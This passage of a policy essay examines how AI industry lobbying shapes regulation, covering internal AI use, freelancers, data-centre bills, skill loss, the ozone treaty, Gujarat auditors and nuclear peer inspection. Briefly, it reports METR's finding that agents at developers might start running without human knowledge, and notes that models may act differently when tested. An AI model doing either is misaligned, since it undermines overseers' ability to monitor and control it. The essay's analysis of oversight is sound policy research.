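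Self-interest could explain the difference, since a rule that discouraged employers from replacing staff would reduce developers' sales. But the difference could also reflect what developers are able to do. Developers can test whether their models help people make weapons, but they cannot run a system of unemployment benefits. The post also argues that no company would commit to limits on its own market power. Yet in the category that includes this risk, Anthropic scored 1.3 and DeepMind 1.0, both above the average of 0.85. The category also covers other risks, and the scores are one person's, so they don't settle whether the claim is true.

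### AI at work inside the developers

The first prediction was that coalitions neglect risks from their members' own use of AI. For developers, the most important use is building more AI. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

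Faster research leaves outsiders less time to find and prepare for new dangers. Internal use also brings its own dangers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents there "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start running on a small scale without human knowledge.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, meaning a year of work would bring what used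 to take between 13 months and almost three years.

Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is equally consistent with a sincere fear of a race and with protecting trade secrets. A company that only wanted to keep shortcuts from competitors should be willing to show the same evidence to a regulator bound to secrecy, so its response to a requirement to do so would help distinguish the two motives. Publishing everything might not have resolved the uncertainty, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

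The assessment also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. That figure is consistent with the public statement, but few readers would have guessed it was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

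Most AI rules focus on the later stages of a system's life. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents mention risks most often in connection with deploying and operating a system. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and the model doubles the pace of research. By the time a rule on releases applies, the developer will have made as much progress as it used to make in six months.

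Some existing and proposed laws do address internal use, however. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report on its risks. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) says the federal draft of June 2026 would have required reports of incidents such as a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), either of which can happen before release. Anthropic's draft also addressed AI that automates AI research, which counts against the prediction that a developer will keep its own conduct out of a bill.

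Timing probably explains the gap in earlier laws better than lobbying does. California adopted SB 53 in 2025, and METR thinks AI assistance contributed less than other factors to the acceleration late that year. Legislators would also have struggled to define AI-driven self-improvement, since Lorica notes that it is still unclear what counts. Missing evidence will be a weaker excuse for laws written in 2027.

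### Workers without a union

Several AI adopters have made protecting jobs a central demand. The Teamsters want human operators in self-driving trucks, Hollywood's writers won minimum staff numbers, and the Illinois regulator praised the state's therapy law for protecting providers' jobs. The second prediction is therefore wrong if it means that coalitions overlook job loss altogether, but it is more plausible if it means they overlook job loss among people whom no coalition member represents.

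Freelancers face risks that these coalitions leave out. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research showing that after ChatGPT's launch, weekly online job postings for writing, app and web development fell by 21% compared with postings for manual work. The Writers Guild's contract protects a screenwriter who receives an AI draft from a studio, but a freelance copywriter whose client sends her an AI draft and offers half her usual fee has to accept or look for another client.

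The federal draft of June 2026 would have required more transparency about some AI-related layoffs, as PYMNTS notes. That is more than most federal documents on AI offer workers, but it would probably miss freelancers. If a company dismisses 10 employees and stops sending work to 40 freelancers, only the 10 employees count as laid off.

A law on AI-related job losses is also hard to write. A company whose sales are falling may buy AI software and cut 100 jobs in the same month, and its managers may not know how many of those jobs the software replaced. Hung and colleagues suggest that the parties find it hard to agree on questions about who gains and who loses, especially when so many people are affected. General law fills some of the gap, because employees can usually claim unemployment benefits whatever caused the layoff, though freelancers often cannot.

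It is less plausible that nobody asked for a rule. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) says voters raised AI at every event in the first week of his campaign for Congress, before he had planned to mention it. Perriello opposes AI preemption and had reason to stress such questions, though other candidates also campaigned on AI. But worried voters don't bring legislators a draft bill and a list of amendments. If lobbying works by providing legislators with free staff work, freelancers have no staff to offer, and their problem could go unaddressed even if no company lobbied against a solution.

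The neglect extends beyond lobbying. Hazra and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers concentrate on misuse and catastrophic risks and pay too little attention to how AI affects work. Some of these researchers are employed by developers, but many aren't.

### Communities near data centres

People who live near data centres have had more success, at least on electricity bills. In September 2026, Congress was debating AI regulation with no vote expected soon, while the House was preparing to vote on a bill about data centres' energy costs (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). The House passed the bill by 417 votes to three (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*).

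The bill was weak. It only required state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the electricity they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). A Senate Democrat blocked it for not going far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

On 19 November the Senate passed a much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), by 62 votes to 33. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it would direct federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, estimated that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. If all of the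 extra $3.5 billion a year went to the country's roughly 130 million households, each would save about $27 a year.

That fits poorly with Olson's theory, under which a large group with so little at stake per person should struggle to get anything. Electricity customers did well because data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. They also get a bill every month, so they can see this cost more easily than most of the harms AI may cause.

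Neighbours also complain of noise and heavy water use, and the bill may leave them worse off on both. It would change the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess a project's effects and let the public comment before approval. The Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation objected to those changes and to new limits on court challenges. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted against the bill because it changed historic preservation law in ways that Tribes opposed.

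The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the payments "token ratepayer protections" in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). It also said the bill would override some of the few powers that local, state and Tribal authorities have over technology companies. An extra $3.5 billion a year seems more than token for the customers who would otherwise pay it. But a family next to a noisy cooling system would get the same $27 as a family 500 miles away, and might lose a chance to challenge the project in court.

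The prediction about outsiders therefore needs refining. Legislators addressed a cost that voters share across the country, but gave less protection to the smaller number of people who live beside the buildings. The bill's supporters dispute part of this. Todd Snitchler, who heads a trade association of power suppliers whose members would sell some of the electricity, said the bill would get infrastructure built "without weakening environmental protections".

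The bill's nearly 500 pages also cover nuclear plants, power lines, pipelines and other projects. Its sponsors had reasons to want faster permits for all of them, so the bill should not be treated as the work of an AI coalition. Only 38 of the federal documents in Hung and colleagues' count mention AI's environmental harm, but this gap is less serious than it looks because general environmental law applies to data centres as well. BAAJA, which went next to the House, would change that general law.

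### Losing skills to AI

Help that people want from AI may harm them slowly. Hazra and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who relied on GPT-4 while practising mathematics did worse when they later had to work alone. Students may not notice this harm, and their school may not notice it either if it marks only homework.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that developers and researchers have overlooked both this loss of skill and addiction to chatbots. They searched the technical documents of seven companies' models and the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. They found no conference papers on the loss of skill. Their search will miss papers that describe these risks in other words, but the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

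Lawmakers seem to have paid more attention to dependence than researchers have. In Hung and colleagues' count, 82 documents mentioned over-reliance and unsafe use, more than twice as many as mentioned inequality and worse jobs. The over-reliance category is broad, though, and includes trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* found almost nothing on the gradual loss of ability in any of the 21 laws and policies it examined.

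Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, though they admit that the list relies heavily on their own perceptions. Companies prioritize harms that existing law covers. They also prefer problems that are easy to detect. A tester can spot a violent image in one reply but would need months to see whether a user's writing had deteriorated. Companies also sell more when users depend on their products. Chalkidis and Søgaard think academic researchers tend to follow the industry's interests.

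False statements, like lost skills, can be hard to detect, since a tester may need to check each one against other sources. Developers still work hard on accuracy because customers want it. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain why developers do so little about lost skills, and the commercial motive probably accounts for part of it. For laws, a better explanation is that legislators who wrote AI bills in 2023 and 2024 had few long-term studies of chatbot users to draw on.

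The American Federation of Teachers provides some evidence against the third prediction, that coalitions neglect slow harms. AI companies pay for its training academy, but its president has called for limits on AI tools aimed at students, which would reduce students' dependence on them. The union has not asked for similar limits on teachers' use of AI, although any loss of teachers' skills would be just as slow.

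A loss of skill would also weaken the professional rules that rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In the research on dictated medical notes, human checking removed 88% of significant errors. In the test of three commercial AI scribes, 31.3% of drafts contained an error. If clinicians caught 88% of those errors, about 4% of signed notes would still contain one. If years of working with AI scribes lowered their success to 70%, a figure invented for illustration, that share would rise to about 9%. Nobody knows whether such a decline is happening.

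### Powers to hold back a model

Counting the risks a law mentions shows little about its remedies, because a law can discuss a danger at length without giving anyone the power to stop it. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* offers a rough measure of enforcement. It groups its 29 risks into eight categories, which makes 168 combinations of a text and a category. Only 2% of these, or about three, had provisions backed by enforcement, and those provisions were almost entirely in the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The figure is low partly because the post includes declarations and voluntary policies, which cannot impose penalties.

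New York offers a better test of the fourth prediction, that coalitions neglect remedies that stop a product. The legislature's RAISE Act banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the governor obtained a version without the ban. Somebody had clearly asked for the ban, and legislators had worded it so that a majority would support it, though critics could fairly object that "unreasonable" was vague. The outcome fits the prediction, but the change in wording alone does not show who persuaded the governor. Anthropic's request that courts have the power to halt models counts against the prediction, despite the weaknesses of its draft.

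METR's findings show how hard such a power would be to use. Suppose a law let a regulator delay any model that had doubled the pace of a developer's research. If the evidence were consistent with any speedup from 1.1 to 2.9 times, neither the regulator nor the developer could prove whether the pace had doubled, and whichever had to prove its case would lose. The law's effect would depend almost entirely on who bore the burden of proof, as it did with asbestos.

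### What a data-centre moratorium would miss

If industry influence caused all these gaps, measures the industry opposes should fill them. Data-centre moratoria are the most prominent example. AI Now wrote after the November elections that voters had chosen representatives who champion such moratoria. A moratorium protects people near proposed sites from noise, water use and higher bills, and it stops a product, at least for a time. It would also slow developers' research if they ran short of computing power.

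Moratoria have large gaps, however. A halt to new construction does nothing for people who already live beside a data centre. A county ban may only move new sites to the next county, where residents may have less influence. A national halt would avoid that problem but could push construction abroad, and electricians and other building workers would lose their jobs. The bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez would end the halt once federal safeguards exist, so its effect on other risks would depend on those safeguards.

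Other measures without industry backing are narrow too. The Teamsters' bill on self-driving trucks would protect truck drivers but not the dispatchers whose work software may also replace. Campaigners, whether or not they use AI, concentrate on the harms their own members and supporters feel. A group's remedy also does not always match its members' problem. National Nurses United supports the national halt on data centre construction, but a hospital could still buy software that does part of a nurse's job and run it in an existing data centre.

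## When does industry participation produce strong rules?

Excluding AI companies would not be enough to make the rules strong, because campaigners outside the industry leave gaps too. In a few other fields, companies have helped write or enforce rules that worked. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont owned nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont promised to stop production if credible research found a significant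 threat, but urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont reasoned that any damage would be gradual enough to leave time for research.

DuPont opposed broad limits on CFCs for more than a decade. When American consumers and regulators turned against CFC aerosols in the 1970s, American producers lost about 20% of the global market and were left with idle capacity and low profits. In 1980 the EPA proposed wider limits, and DuPont helped organise producers and users against them. It then stopped funding research on substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

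In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up, and one of the DuPont scientists expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit. The treaty governments signed a year later required them to halve CFC production over roughly ten years, which was milder than the American rules DuPont had feared.

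In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the northern hemisphere was losing ozone too. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont's motives are disputed. DuPont later told Congress that it had acted voluntarily and on the science, but Greenpeace argued in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, that the company had planned all along to control the market for substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe find a strong commercial motive. The industry expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of common CFCs, and few companies could make them. If a producer replaced 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne with 40 tonnes of a substitute at $5,000 a tonne, its revenue would rise from $100,000 to $200,000. But customers would pay that price only if governments restricted CFCs.

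DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s and still fought limits, so the prospect of profit does not explain the timing very well. By 1986 the evidence was more alarming and the threat of American regulation was real. The substitutes probably made it easier for DuPont to accept a conclusion its own scientists had reached.

DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits producers would make as CFCs became scarce, and it limited some substitutes over DuPont's objections. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to avoid cleaning them, before DuPont had a replacement to sell. Still, DuPont supported a ban on one of its main products. This is the clearest exception so far to the prediction that coalitions neglect remedies that stop a product.

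### Scheduled reviews and a measured recovery

The cuts first agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. But the treaty also required experts to review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Countries can then speed up existing cuts by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without each having to ratify the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

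Falkner (2005) explains in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies strongly influenced these decisions. Governments never seriously considered running their own research on substitutes, so they relied on industry to learn how fast they could cut CFCs. They invited company experts onto the treaty's technology panel, which advised in 1989 that the world could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000.

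Disagreements between companies made this advice more useful. Producers of methyl chloroform, an ozone-destroying solvent, lobbied against limits on it, but electronics firms had already found replacements for such solvents. This weakened the producers' case, and governments added the solvent to the treaty in 1990. Industry experts still take part in the reviews. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) reflects the work of hundreds of scientists, and one chapter has a co-author from the air-conditioning industry's trade association.

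The treaty has cut ozone-depleting substances by 99.5%. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

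The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the greatest loss of ozone in 2025 was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, and quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared observations with climate models to separate the effect of the cuts from natural variation, and found with high statistical confidence that the cuts were driving the recovery.

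### The warming that the substitutes caused

Chemical makers replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy much less ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which destroy practically none. But both are powerful greenhouse gases. Falkner writes that industry and government officials wanted substitutes on the market quickly and largely ignored warnings that these chemicals might need limits too. DuPont and the French producer Elf Atochem later helped win an extension that allowed some uses of HCFCs until 2030.

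Another option was available for at least some uses. In the early 1990s Greenpeace commissioned ten refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons, which do little harm to the ozone layer or the climate. German manufacturers first opposed the design, then adopted it, and by 1996 it had 90% of the country's household market. In the United States, safety rules effectively kept such refrigerators out, and manufacturers had already chosen an HFC. The safety concern was real, because hydrocarbons are flammable, but the industry also had little reason to revisit its choice.

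By 2016, global HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing older chemicals and more people were buying cooling equipment. That October, countries agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80–85% over the following decades. The cuts should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the treaty's UN administrators, the Ozone Secretariat. HFC production and use peaked in 2023. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment.

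The gap lasted 29 years, partly for legal reasons. HFCs did not damage ozone, and countries could not add a new family of chemicals by a simple vote. Commercial interests also mattered. By 2016 Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, were selling newer refrigerants that warm the climate far less, and both companies supported the amendment.

The treaty still brought benefits despite the delay, including for the climate. CFCs are also potent greenhouse gases, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) says that the treaty has greatly reduced the warming that ozone-depleting substances cause. But it might have reduced warming sooner if fewer of the people choosing substitutes had planned to sell them.

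Cheating is another problem, but scientists can detect some of it by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Air samples also contain more HFC-23, a by-product of making an HCFC, than countries' reported emissions would produce. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their November 2026 meeting, countries asked for more analysis of this discrepancy but could not agree on new monitoring stations.

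### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Scientists can sample the air without a chemical company's permission, but a regulator that wants to know what one factory's chimney emits often relies on an auditor paid by the factory. Credit rating agencies and evaluators of AI models face the same conflict of interest. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to reduce it.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half to follow new rules:

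- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so no plant could withhold it.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

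The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction. The cuts came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Accurate reports might have achieved little if the regulator had been unable to punish polluters.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The results also come from one state with unusually corrupt audits, and a system whose auditors were already fairly honest would have less room to improve.

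### What carries over to AI evaluators

The payment rules could carry over to AI with few changes. A law could require developers to pay a fee into a common pool and let a public body assign the evaluators. An evaluator could then report a serious danger without risking future work from the developer.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could measure smoke. Only a handful of developers train the most advanced models, and few outside organisations can test them well. Even if assigned at random, an evaluator that expected to work for a developer later, perhaps as a consultant, would have a reason to please it. Limits on such work would help but might shrink the small supply of experts.

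The repeat measurements are the hardest part to transfer to AI. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke and an engineer finds 300 soon afterwards, the auditor probably cheated or made a serious mistake. But if one evaluator gets a model to give dangerous biological advice in 2% of attempts and another does so in 20%, the second may have used better prompts. A regulator that punished every such difference would encourage evaluators to use the same methods, including weak ones. Models may also behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested.

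An inspector can check whether an AI developer ran the tests it promised, reported an incident on time or restricted access to a model's weights. For harder questions, such as how dangerous a model is, a regulator could plant a known flaw in a test model and see which evaluators find it. This would measure the evaluators' skill and diligence without requiring agreement on the danger of a real model, though evaluators who are good at finding planted flaws might still miss natural ones.

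### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened every American company that ran a nuclear plant, since the public and the government could turn against all of them. The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants before the year ended. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than 100 interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a remarkable change afterwards. The title refers to the operators' knowledge that one company's mistake could ruin the rest.

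INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to examine each plant. It also ranks the plants at a closed annual meeting of chief executives, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A chief executive whose plant ranks last has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that INPO also directs the industry's training academy.

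Safety improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, years of INPO criticism failed to persuade the managers to change. The Commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty, and stronger pressure from INPO then helped force out the company's leaders.

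Both systems can miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The damage had developed over several years despite inspections by INPO and the Commission.

INPO keeps its plant evaluations secret from the public. This may make operators more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents residents from finding out how their local plant ranks. A campaign group sued for some of INPO's safety reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Commission to withhold them. The Commission can see the plant evaluations. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the Commission used them in place of its own inspections, although the Commission had sometimes left INPO to warn the industry about a safety problem.

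AI developers have less reason to help one another than American electricity companies did in the 1980s. Most of those companies had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. A disaster at one AI developer could lead to strict laws for all of them, but after a smaller failure, customers might switch to a rival.

### Conditions for strong rules

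The cases suggest five conditions under which companies are more likely to accept strict rules and the rules are more likely to work. The table applies them to the ozone treaty, American nuclear power and the most advanced AI.

| Condition | Ozone treaty | Nuclear operators | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credible harsher fallback** | Stricter American limits on CFCs | Closure by the federal regulator | State laws, unless Congress preempts them |
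| **Shared exposure to one member's failure** | Moderate, since the public blamed CFCs and not one producer | Strong | Strong for a disaster, weak for smaller failures |
| **Available substitutes** | Yes, at a higher price | Safer ways to run the same plants | Varies by use; often an older model or human work |
| **Independent checking** | Scientists sample the air | Federal inspectors as well as INPO | Required in Illinois; mostly voluntary elsewhere |
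| **Power to tighten the rule** | Regular reviews and binding votes | The regulator can issue new rules and orders | Mostly requires new legislation |

Two successes cannot prove that all five conditions are necessary, particularly when people remember them because they succeeded, but other cases provide some support. Chemical makers accepted stronger federal powers after state laws made their fallback harsher. The bank supervision that failed to save Bear Stearns had neither a credible fallback nor much independent checking.

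Shared exposure seems to be the least reliable condition. The Bhopal disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, but the industry's Responsible Care programme did not reduce members' pollution. Companies that share a reputation may protect it by becoming safer or by keeping their problems quiet, though independent checking makes problems harder to hide.

Substitutes matter because they change what a strict rule costs. A developer with a cheap method of keeping dangerous knowledge out of its models might support a law requiring every competitor to do the same, just as DuPont supported a ban that created a market for its new chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe advise environmentalists to look for companies that would gain from strict rules. This is useful advice, but the history of HFCs suggests also asking what harm the substitute would do and setting a date in the law to review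 it.

### A seat for public-interest groups

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1991 that a public-interest group take part whenever a regulator negotiates with a company. The group would see everything the regulator sees and could take the company to court if the regulator did not. Companies might win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

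For AI, access to information might be the most valuable of these rights. A group bound to secrecy could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment and said whether the company had a good reason to remove it. The right to sue would also strengthen the fallback, because a company could no longer avoid penalties by persuading the regulator alone. A seat without money for technical staff would achieve much less. It also wouldn't guarantee a voice to freelancers or residents near data centres, since somebody still has to decide which group represents the public.

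Negotiating the text with every side has a poor record. In *negotiated rulemaking*, an American agency asks the affected groups to agree on a draft before it publishes a proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* notes that the method arose from dissatisfaction with slow, adversarial procedures, and that critics doubt whether it saves time or prevents lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that opponents had challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall, and argued that formal negotiation can create new disputes.

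Twelve rules are a small sample, and an agency might choose to negotiate the rules most likely to cause trouble anyway. Freeman and Langbein, in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, defend the method because participants think better of the process and its results. That is a real benefit, but participants can be satisfied with a rule that harms people who took no part in the negotiation. A requirement for consensus also lets each member block rules on its own conduct. Public-interest groups would probably gain more from information and the right to sue than from sharing that veto.

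### Expertise, money and published drafts

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. An agency that can test models itself depends less on the companies' descriptions of them. Its experts could also repeat some of the evaluators' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. But expertise does not give an agency legal power, which the SEC's staff lacked at Bear Stearns.

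Wei and colleagues also want independent funding for AI research and advocacy, stronger ethics and transparency rules, and better access to policymakers for civil society. Like the common pool in Gujarat, independent funding would help because the people who assess a company would not need its support. Access is easier to provide than expertise, but groups without staff may not be able to use it.

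Lawmakers could also publish the drafts and amendments that outside groups send them and name the senders. This would have settled some of the argument over the Word file in the 2016 chemicals reform. Anthropic's draft shows how publication can work, since within days of the leak the company promised to revise the section on state laws. Lobbyists could make their requests by phone instead, so the rule would need to cover calls and meetings too. Publication also helps only if someone has time to read the drafts, and an ordinary amendment would attract far less attention than Anthropic's draft did.

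None of these measures creates a harsher fallback, but Congress could preserve the existing one by keeping state AI laws in force until a federal regulator has its standards, staff and inspections in place. Developers would then have a reason to help the regulator start quickly. To avoid another long delay like the one over HFCs, the law could require a review every year or two and let the regulator tighten the rules afterwards without a new statute. The reviews would be this frequent because AI changes much faster than refrigerants. A regulator with the power to change the rules could misuse it or loosen them under pressure, so it should have to publish its reasons and evidence.

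### What regulators lose by excluding industry

The ozone negotiations suggest that keeping companies out of the drafting altogether, though simpler, could produce worse rules. Without company experts, governments would have known less about how quickly factories could change, and might have set the early deadlines too late or demanded changes that no one could make. AI regulators depend on industry even more, because developers hold most of the evidence about their newest models and how they use them internally.

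Regulators can obtain that information and draft the rules themselves, without negotiating the text with companies. They can require test results from developers, question the developers' engineers and ask competitors to criticise one another's claims. On methyl chloroform, the electronics firms that had replaced their solvents were more useful witnesses than the companies that made it. A hospital that has stopped using an AI scribe, or a developer that already delays its own releases, could be a similarly useful witness on AI.
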